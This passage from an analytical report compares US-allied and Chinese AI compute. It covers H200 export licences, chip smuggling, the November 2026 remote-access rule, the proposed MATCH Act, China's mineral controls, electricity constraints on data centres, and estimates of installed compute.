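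The ranges in the middle rows come from different assumptions about manufacturing. American buyers lose nothing if Nvidia's suppliers can make extra chips for China, but if the suppliers are at full capacity, every chip for China is one fewer for someone else. The choice of assumption makes little difference when 4% of the chips go to China, but a large difference when the share is much higher. With supply fixed, China would need only about 41% of American output to match the United States. Memory makers had sold nearly everything they could make in 2026, so the fixed-supply figures are probably the better guide for that year.

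All these ratios compare China with the United States alone. Adding the quarter of American chips that goes to partners raises the first ratio from 31 to 41, a little above the allied lead of 34 to 38 estimated earlier from 2026 production.

The Trump administration declined to sell the B30A, so those cases remain hypothetical. McGuire made a similar estimate for the H200, assuming that Nvidia would sell three million to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would give China more new compute than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, those three million chips would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating when McGuire wrote.

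McGuire's figures use his more aggressive case for Huawei's production, which makes the effect of the imports look smaller. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so importing three million would add 3 million H100-equivalents to the 1.1 million that China is producing in 2026. Each H200 also uses 141 gigabytes of scarce HBM and provides about half as much computing power per gigabyte as Nvidia's average 2026 chip. If the memory supply is fixed, making three million H200s would deprive other buyers of about 5.8 million H100-equivalents of newer chips. Together, these effects would reduce the allied lead in compute acquired that year from 34 to 38 times China's total to about 8 or 9 times.

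Such sales would also weaken the memory controls. Three million H200s contain about 420 million gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as Chinese firms stockpiled before the ban. American rules forbid selling that memory to China on its own, but a licence for the finished chip covers the memory inside it.

### What happened to the H200s

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60% and Huawei's domestic production about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that Huawei ordered from foreign factories through front companies.

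Washington approved roughly the volume of chips that Grunewald's forecast required. The forecast implied imports of roughly 750,000 H200s, counting each B300 as nearly four H200s on IFP's measure. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 879,868 chips were approved, based on records that a congressional committee released on 19 November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

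There is little sign that the chips arrived. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia has said its share of the Chinese market fell to zero. Some chips may have arrived after the period the records cover, but TrendForce forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, which would leave little of it for H200s.

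In 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic ones. IFP suggested that the bans might be leverage to obtain better chips and expected them to be short-lived or to narrow. McGuire thought they were almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If so, the tactic has lasted longer than one would expect from a country short of compute. Any forecast of legal imports now has to make assumptions about both what Washington will license and what Beijing will let companies buy.

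Without the H200s, Grunewald's forecast falls to 128,000 B300-equivalents, which is below his range. But his total may still be about right, because he expected Chinese factories to produce much less than Epoch AI now expects. China's output of 1.1 million H100-equivalents equals about 290,000 B300s on IFP's measure, excluding any smuggled chips.

If all 880,000 licensed chips had been H200s and had reached China in 2026, they would have increased China's new compute that year by 80%. The allied lead for the year would have been a factor of about 18 to 20, roughly half of what it is without those chips.

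### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary too much to support a precise ratio. Grunewald's forecast leaves about 48,000 B300-equivalents for smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends together, while IFP's 4% comes to 276,000. Using the smaller number in IFP's model gives a ratio of 24 in America's favor instead of 11.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Neither side at the hearing had a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

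The best-known case shows how long enforcement can take. Commerce officials began investigating possible chip diversion in 2024, and the inquiry came to centre on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The department had not publicly accused Nvidia of wrongdoing by late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A smuggled processor can do much of its useful work in two years, so even successful prosecutions may come too late to change how much compute China had.

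### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

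The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which regulators calculate by multiplying a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

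Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Commerce Department will decide applications case by case, so the effect on Chinese companies depends on how many it approves. Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, are exempt if their operators file reports and check their customers. The exemption could be hard to police because the processors that rank videos can often train language models too.

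To limit smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent. The department considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unacceptably high. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories and packaging firms to treat a chip from a designer in a restricted country as harmless, which should reduce the chance of another case like TSMC making dies for Huawei.

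The rule's effect on the measured lead depends on how a forecaster counts chips. When a Chinese company loses access to rented processors, they stay where they are and somebody else can use them. Counts by location or owner would not change. In a count by user, China would lose compute and other customers would gain it, which widens the lead more than an export ban that only stopped a sale. A later section discusses estimates of how much foreign compute Chinese companies rent, which matter for judging the rule.

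The rule could still change. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects objections to the limit and to how the rule adds up linked sites. President Trump has hinted at a stricter policy. He told reporters on 20 November that he would not allow data centres to go to other countries because China would take them all. EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

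### The MATCH Act

The largest possible change for the 2030s would come from a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would require the American government to press its allies to adopt its restrictions on chipmaking tools. If an ally had not done so within 150 days, the government would have to impose the restrictions itself on any of that country's tools that contain American parts or technology. The government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

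The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, which China's 7-nanometre production depends on. It would bar every factory in China from buying them, except existing foreign-owned ones. At present, Chinese factories that make older chips can still buy some of these machines, and their owners may later use them to make advanced chips. The bill also covers the tools that make vertical connections through stacked memory chips, so it would slow China's production of HBM as well as logic chips.

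Chinese companies would lose servicing too. The bill would require officials to deny licences for repairs, spare parts, software updates and training at factories that make advanced chips, and at every facility belonging to certain companies. It names Huawei and Hua Hong, and covers SMIC and CXMT by referring to an earlier law. It also covers all Chinese toolmakers, so those building immersion machines could lose the foreign parts they still need.

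FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement from an American lobby group, argues that the bill would close the gap between American controls and weaker allied ones. Whenever the United States acts alone, American toolmakers lose sales to allied competitors and China still gets the machines.

European governments object to the United States setting their export policy. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies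 must agree on controls and offered closer coordination instead. ASML makes about 20% of its sales in China. JP Morgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

The MATCH Act was not law on 5 December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. 葉 reports that a final vote on the defence bill should come before the holiday recess. Sjoerdsma's priority is to get the Act removed from the defence bill, because he thinks attaching it makes adoption much more likely. Negotiators could also keep a weaker version of the Act. If the Senate text became law at the end of December, the deadline for allies would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

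Goldman's forecast depends heavily on the outcome, as a rough calculation shows. Under Goldman's assumptions, SMIC would have capacity for 90,000 to 120,000 advanced wafers a month by mid-2027. If expansion stopped there and yield still rose to 75% by 2035, SMIC would supply 68,000 to 90,000 wafers a month after losses. That would leave 85% to 89% of Goldman's forecast demand unmet, instead of 34%.

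This scenario is harsh because it leaves out other factories, machines in storage and any that China builds itself. The DUV machines already in China probably outnumber the immersion machines that Goldman's 2035 supply would need. Many of them make memory and older chips, but a determined government could reassign some. In that case, the ban on servicing might do more damage than the ban on sales, because multiple patterning needs precisely aligned machines and Chinese engineers would have to maintain them alone.

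### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) reports that ASML called the MATCH Act a terrible idea that would backfire by speeding up Chinese toolmaking. ASML has sales to protect, but the mechanism is plausible. A chipmaker that can buy a proven Dutch machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. When it can no longer buy the Dutch machine, the Chinese toolmaker gets a guaranteed customer and thousands of production wafers on which to find faults. The state also has a stronger reason to pay for the next version, which engineers can improve using what they learned from the first.

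Some of the evidence is consistent with the view that export controls encourage China to develop substitutes. Chinese factories avoided domestic lithography machines while they could buy from ASML, and most of the recent rise in the Chinese-made share of their equipment came after the American controls of October 2022. When high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce, Huawei designed a high-volume processor that did not need it.

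China's chip programme is older than the export controls, as people who doubt that the controls spurred it usually point out. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. AI Futures Project dates the start of China's DUV effort to 2002 or 2011. This timing is good evidence against the claim that the controls caused the state funding. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they guaranteed demand for Chinese lithography machines, because a decade of subsidies had not persuaded factories to buy them.

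It is also hard to tell how much of the recent progress the controls caused. China was building factories quickly over the same period, which gave local toolmakers more buyers, and officials were encouraging domestic purchases. Chinese toolmakers have a much smaller share of the home market in lithography, where the controls are tightest, than in etching, which suggests that losing access to foreign tools is not enough to produce good domestic ones.

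The case for selling finished chips is weaker than the case for selling tools. Its supporters say that Nvidia's sales would take customers from Huawei and slow its growth. IFP replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing can reserve customers for it anyway, for instance by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. As long as memory limits Huawei's output, losing some customers would not reduce how many processors it makes. The case for selling chips would be stronger if Bernstein is right that Chinese supply will exceed demand in 2028, since Huawei would then be competing for buyers.

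The size of the two effects also matters. In McGuire's scenario, China imports 7.5 million H200s over two years. Domestic HBM would allow Huawei to produce just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028. If refusing to sell the H200s led Huawei to double that output, the extra chips would take more than seven years to make up for the missing imports, and most of the H200s would have worn out by then.

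For tools, the answer depends much more on when China can make its own immersion machines. If AI Futures Project's dates are right, a ban from 2027 would deprive China of most of the decade's growth in capacity, even if it sped up domestic work by a year or two. If UBS's earlier dates are right, the loss would be shorter, and China could enter the late 2030s with toolmakers that no foreign government can cut off. The MATCH Act's ban on parts for those toolmakers makes this outcome less likely. Controls on tools probably speed up Chinese toolmaking but still leave China with less compute in 2035 than it would have without them.

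### China's controls on minerals

China can retaliate by withholding materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of the world's gallium. Chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets in their motors, and some power electronics use gallium. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, and that it would review uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. The next month, it suspended these rules for a year as part of a truce in which the United States also suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

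Only an extreme shortage would remove the allied lead. If a shortage cut allied output by 20%, the 2026 lead would still be 27 to 30. Chip and tool makers need fairly small quantities, and they can stockpile. A long embargo could still delay new factories and ASML machines, which would slow allied growth some years later.

The minerals may be more useful to China as a bargaining tool. The 2025 truce shows that Washington will give up some controls to keep supplies flowing, and forecasts that assume fixed American rules omit this. China's commerce ministry threatened new countermeasures two days before the remote-access rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If China used minerals as leverage again and Washington responded by licensing more chip exports, the effect on the AI lead could appear within months, much sooner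 than any damage to allied factories.

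## Electricity for data centres

China's clearest advantage in AI inputs is electricity. Goldman Sachs expects the country to have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, while American developers already struggle to get power for their planned data centres. How much this changes the AI lead depends on whether each side runs out of chips or power first.

### Power plants, energy and grid connections

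A power plant's installed capacity is the most it can produce at any moment, measured in gigawatts. Its firm capacity is the part that a grid operator can count on when demand peaks. The energy it generates is its output over time. One gigawatt running at full output all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours. These measures differ widely for solar power. If 100 gigawatts of panels average 15% of their maximum output, they generate about 131 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 876 for a plant of the same size running at full output all year. They add almost nothing to firm capacity on a winter evening unless batteries have stored some of their output.

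A data centre also needs a grid connection that can deliver enough power to its site. 李 reports in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* that Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt project in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or even spring 2029, because the approval process for its transmission restarted. Servers installed there before then could not all run, even if the rest of the country had spare electricity.

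China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, the United States 4,400, the EU 2,700 and Japan 1,000. The allied countries together generated about as much as China. China's advantage is in growth. It added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity that year, while the United States added about 50. However, more than four fifths of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, so firm capacity grew much less. In its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects demand in 2026 to rise by 5.5% in China and by nearly 2% in the United States. China's increase would be about 550 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

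The United States still has far more power connected to data centres than China. American grids supplied about 64 gigawatts to data centres and cryptocurrency miners in 2025, 25% more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues at the consultancy Rystad Energy, puts China's data-centre capacity at 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

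### How far China's spare capacity would stretch

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 forecasts that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, roughly double the current amount (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Earlier in the year the agency had forecast 950. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it said that shortages of chips and electrical equipment made much faster growth unlikely before 2030, but that demand could exceed its forecast afterwards. Its 2025 report forecast about 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2035, with scenarios from 700 to 1,700, and its newer central projection is close to that path.

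In November 2025, Goldman forecast that China would have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity. Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* reports that this would be three times what the world's data centres are likely to need in 2030, which implies a need of about 133 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley's forecast is much higher, at 316 gigawatts of data-centre computing equipment worldwide in 2030, up from 136 at the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). On that forecast, China's spare capacity would be only 1.3 times what the world's computing equipment needs, and cooling would use up most of the difference.

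The forecasters disagree partly because they count different things. Morgan Stanley counts rated capacity, while Goldman's figure looks closer to average use. Data centres draw less than their full rating because operators fill them gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. The IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours is equivalent to an average of 114 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley's 316 gigawatts of equipment would have to run at little more than a third of its rating to match that average, so Morgan Stanley probably also expects much faster growth than the IEA does.

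Goldman does not appear to have replaced its 400-gigawatt figure, but its *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) forecasts that data centres' power demand will grow by 220% between 2023 and 2030, up from an earlier forecast of 175%. That makes demand in 2030 about 16% higher, so China's spare capacity would be about 2.6 times world demand instead of three times. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) reports that Goldman expects effective spare capacity in the United States to fall by 2030 to below 15%, the level the industry considers critical.

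China's electricity surplus is partly a problem, and Beijing wants data centres to help solve it. Damien Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) describes an energy plan, released in June 2026, that calls for connecting data centres to green power. Much of this power is in western regions such as Inner Mongolia, where Huawei and ByteDance have secured sites for large clusters. Distance matters little for training a model, but it delays answers to users in the eastern cities. Even so, the IEA expects coal to supply nearly half of the electricity used by Chinese AI data centres in 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

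### Morgan Stanley's American shortfall

Morgan Stanley has revised its estimate of the American power shortfall several times. One estimate, 44 gigawatts through 2028, left out power that doesn't require waiting for an ordinary grid connection, such as from generators at the data centre. Including these sources reduced the estimate to about 13 gigawatts, according to *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*. *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) reported that the bank had raised its estimate to 47 gigawatts because it expected Nvidia to sell more chips.

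By August 2026 Morgan Stanley put the US data centre power gap at 38 gigawatts. Developers need 68 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028, of which projects under construction account for 15 and the grid can supply another 15 (The Motley Fool, 2026). In October the bank estimated a gap of 32 gigawatts, or 34% of developers' needs, but that figure already includes possible power from gas turbines and fuel cells (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028*, 2026). These supply about 25 gigawatts in the bank's forecast, so the gap without them is at least 57, compared with 38 in August.

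| Morgan Stanley's forecast | Gap before faster sources of power | Gap after them |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, to 2028 | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
| December 2025, for 2025–28 | 47 GW | no figure |
| August 2026, for 2026–28 | 38 GW | no figure |
| October 2026, for 2026–28 | at least 57 GW | 32 GW |

On a like-for-like basis, the remaining gap has more than doubled because demand has grown. The gap of 32 gigawatts is 34% of needs, which implies total needs of about 94 gigawatts, up from 68 two months earlier. Another report from October, covered in 财联社's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026), says the gap could reach 77 gigawatts. That report concerns the market for on-site power, so its figure may be the gap before on-site equipment fills any of it.

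Other forecasts for America have risen too. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. If total demand grows by 2% a year, as the IEA expects, data centres would use roughly 440 to 840 terawatt-hours. The top of that range would leave about 160 of the 1,000 terawatt-hours in the IEA's global forecast for data centres in the rest of the world.

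### Why forecasts for China range from 289 to 774 terawatt-hours

Selvaraju and colleagues forecast that Chinese data centres will use 289 terawatt-hours in 2030. In 2026 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast 774 terawatt-hours, about 295 more than its earlier forecast of about 479.

Rystad counts the existing 32 gigawatts plus only the 28 gigawatts of new projects that companies have already announced, and says that more will probably follow. Data centres that open in 2030 may not be announced until 2028, so a list made in 2026 will miss many of them. The 289 figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a central forecast.

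Forecasts of electricity use also depend on how heavily operators use their equipment. Energy Connects' *Rystad* puts the firm's forecast for growth in consumption at 19% a year from 2025, which implies about 121 terawatt-hours in 2025. The 32 gigawatts installed that year would then run at about 43% of capacity on average, and the 60 gigawatts expected in 2030 at 55%. At 80%, the same 60 gigawatts would use 420 terawatt-hours, about 45% more than Rystad forecasts.

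Consumption would have to grow by 32% a year from Rystad's 2025 figure to reach 479 terawatt-hours, and by 45% a year to reach 774. Wood Mackenzie may start from a higher base, which would lower those rates. But its forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If China used 774 of the world's 1,000 terawatt-hours, the rest of the world would use 226, about what American data centres alone already use, so either the world total is much too low or the Chinese figure is much too high.

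### Chips or power, whichever is less

Usable compute is the smaller of what the chips allow and what the power allows:

usable compute = min(N, P ÷ p)

Here N is the number of H100-equivalents a country has, P is the power available at finished sites, and p is the power that one H100-equivalent needs, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents that need 1.6 kilowatts each, or 16 gigawatts in total. If it has only 12 gigawatts, it can run 7.5 million of them, even if it acquires more chips of the same kind. If it has 30 gigawatts, it can run all 10 million, and building another power plant would not increase its computing capacity.

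In Epoch AI's optimistic case, which assumes plentiful Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia rates its eight-chip DGX H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. According to Industry Asia Pacific, China requires large new data centres to draw at most 1.25 times the power of their computing equipment, so cooling and other overheads could bring the total to about 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

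Chinese chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix system draws about 560 kilowatts for 384 Ascend 910C chips, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip. Since a 910C is rated at about 0.8 times the performance of an H100, each H100-equivalent takes 1.8 kilowatts before cooling and 2.3 kilowatts with cooling.

| Efficiency of the chips | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 12–18 million | Share of 400 GW |
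|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Nvidia's H100 | 1.6 kW | 19–29 GW | 5–7% |
| Same as Huawei's 910C | 2.3 kW | 27–41 GW | 7–10% |

The second row is probably too high, because Huawei's 2030 chips should be more efficient than one from 2025. The calculation covers only one year's output, but even four years' output at 18 million chips a year, with no gain in efficiency, would need about 164 gigawatts, two fifths of the spare capacity Goldman forecasts. China would still have enough generating capacity if the spare capacity were half that forecast.

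The chips made in the optimistic case would fill most or all of the 28 gigawatts of new data centres that Rystad counts, but those sites must also house ordinary computing and earlier chips. China would therefore need to announce and build many more sites by 2030. It builds quickly, so this looks like a smaller obstacle than making the memory.

The same conversion casts doubt on Wood Mackenzie's forecast. A rise from 121 to 774 terawatt-hours is an extra 75 gigawatts of average demand. If half of that went to AI, it would power about 16 million H100-equivalents running constantly at full power, at the 910C's efficiency. China is producing about 1.1 million in 2026, which need only 2.5 gigawatts. Demand would therefore reach 774 terawatt-hours only with something like Epoch AI's optimistic case, large imports of chips, or very fast growth in ordinary computing.

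Newer chips limit the power that allied data centres need. Nvidia's GB200 racks draw about 130 kilowatts for 72 chips, each rated at about 2.5 H100s, so an H100-equivalent needs about 0.9 kilowatts with the same allowance for cooling. If all the allied processors made in 2026 were that efficient, the 37 to 42 million H100-equivalents would need 33 to 38 gigawatts. That is roughly 14 times as much new power as China's chips need, for 34 to 38 times as much compute.

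李 reports that Morgan Stanley expects 55% of the world's compute to be in the United States. If 34% of new American chips had no power and operators could not move any of them elsewhere, the allied side would lose about a fifth of its new compute. In 2026, that loss would reduce the allied lead to about 27 to 30 times China's output. The actual loss would be smaller because operators would leave their least efficient chips switched off first.

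### Ways to add allied power

The estimates below for gas and batteries come from the IEA, and the one for fuel cells from Morgan Stanley.

| Measure | Likely amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gas generators at data centres | 15–27 GW, mostly in the US | by 2030 |
| Fuel cells | about 6 GW in the US | 2026–28 |
| Batteries at data centres | 20–25 GW worldwide | by 2030 |
| Flexible demand | depends on grid rules | possibly before 2028 |
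| Restarting closed US reactors | about 2.2 GW | by 2029 |

On-site gas is the largest new source, but adding it takes longer than it might seem. The IEA finds that developers must install 30% to 70% more capacity than they use so that a data centre can keep running when a generator fails or needs maintenance. Supplying 20 gigawatts would therefore take 26 to 34 gigawatts of generators. The think tank CSIS, cited by 李, estimates that the American workforce can install only 10 to 20 gigawatts of new gas capacity a year. Power companies want gas plants too, and orders for turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that about a fifth of the planned on-site projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building.

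Batteries can smooth the demand of AI servers, which can change by more than half their rated power within a second. They can also carry a data centre through a short shortage on the grid, which makes flexible demand possible. Grids have to meet the highest peak of the year, so most have spare capacity at other times. A data centre that agrees to draw nothing from the grid for the 50 worst hours of the year gives up only 0.6% of its grid electricity, and it can replace part of that with batteries or generators. In return, the grid company can connect it sooner. Such agreements need few new power plants, so flexible demand could probably provide power earlier than most alternatives where the local lines are strong enough.

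Reactor restarts are a reliable but small source of power. The owners of three closed American reactors, at Palisades, Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold, have announced plans to restart them all by 2029. Together, the three reactors would cover about 7% of the 32-gigawatt gap.

Data centres can also go to other allied countries. Morgan Stanley has already cut its forecast of the American share of world compute from 60% to 55%, though it expects slow approvals in Europe and political risk in the Middle East to limit the shift. The EU has some slack, since the IEA does not expect EU electricity demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028 (*The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*). But energy-intensive industries in the EU paid twice as much for power as those in the United States, and significantly more than those in China, according to pv magazine's *Global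 electricity demand to rise in 2026 as renewables lead, says IEA* (2025). In Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* suggests that data centres will have to compete with faster growth in other demand. Moving data centres to any of these countries would not change the allied total, but moving them to the Gulf would lower it if compute is counted by location rather than by owner.

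### A shortage or just a higher bill

The case that power will limit the allied side around 2030 rests mainly on timing. Morgan Stanley's strategists put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, up from 12 to 16 before the pandemic. A new grid connection can take five to seven years in parts of the United States, so a developer who applies there in 2027 may wait until 2032 or later. If the memory factories due in 2027 and 2028 end the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), many more processors will reach data centres just as the easy sources of power run out.

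Local politics could lengthen the waits. The same strategists found that legislatures in 14 American states were considering some kind of pause on data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Washington to keep supporting construction but sees local decisions as the real constraint, because federal policy cannot override them. McKinsey does not expect a surplus of data centres to ease the pressure. In *Powering AI*, which looks as far as 2035, it attributes about 75% of the expected growth in American power demand over the next decade to data centres, and considers building too little power supply the greater near-term risk.

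The argument against these forecasts is that they measure the gap against developers' plans, and developers plan more than they build. A post published by the IET, the British engineering institution, notes that 140 proposed data centres in Britain would need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's present peak demand. Nobody expects all of them to open. The IEA makes a similar point about other markets in its *World Energy Outlook*. Morgan Stanley also expects much milder delays than its own estimate of the gap suggests. In November 2026 it estimated that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity would slip to 2029 and expected the big cloud companies largely to keep to their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

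AI companies can also afford expensive electricity. An H100 and its cooling use about 14,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $1,100 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined yearly cost of chip and electricity by about 16%, and by less if the building and the rest of the server are included. Companies that pay this much for chips will outbid most other users for power or buy their own generators. Where they cannot get more power at any price, they can replace old chips with more efficient ones. Swapping H100s for GB200s gives a site about 1.8 times as much compute from the same power connection.

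Price therefore cannot be the main obstacle for the allied side, but paying more does little to shorten a seven-year queue. Most likely, a lack of power will delay some American data centres between 2028 and the early 2030s and push others abroad. This would matter more if China's chip supply had grown by then. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Nvidia's output in 2028 is 5.6 to 8.3 times Huawei's in 2030. If a lack of power idled a fifth of Nvidia's chips, the ratio would fall to between 4.4 and 6.7.

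## Investment and installed computing power

The allied lead of 34 to 38 times in 2026 is a ratio of flows. The stock of installed compute also depends on purchases from earlier years:

next year's stock = this year's stock − chips retired + new chips

Suppose China starts with 15% of the world's installed compute but gets only 5% of new chips in the first year, and its share of new chips then rises by two percentage points a year. Suppose also that world purchases grow by about half each year and 10% of every country's stock wears out annually.

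| Year | World's new chips | China's share of new chips | World stock at year's end | Chinese stock | China's share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% | 150 | 16.5 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 7% | 225 | 21.2 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 135 | 9% | 338 | 31.2 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 200 | 11% | 504 | 50.1 | 9.9% |

In year 4, for example, China keeps 28.1 of its 31.2 units and adds 22. Its share of new chips rises throughout, but its share of the stock falls until year 4. That is the first year in which its share of new chips (11%) exceeds its share of the existing stock (9.2%).

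The faster the stock of AI chips is growing, the sooner a change in export rules or Chinese production can shift it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, is growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year and that this will slow to 1.25 by 2031. If a stock multiplies by g in a year and few chips retire, chips added that year make up 1 − 1/g of the total. That share is 55% at today's growth rate and 20% at the 2031 rate. Such a change can therefore shift the stock within a year or two now, but would take much longer in the 2030s.

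Companies also take time to put chips into use. Epoch AI estimates that they had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use, were running about 16 million.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing chip sales among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against each company's capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

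That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's compute. Epoch AI's count by location gave the same share. That count relies on customs records, which show where chips go after Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

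Smuggling may exceed Epoch AI's median estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the power consumption Epoch AI uses for H100 and Blackwell data centres, that is 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, though some may have arrived in 2026. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records exports by first destination, while China records imports by country of origin, so the gap shows how much travels through third countries. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap.

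The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese organisations can use, including what they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
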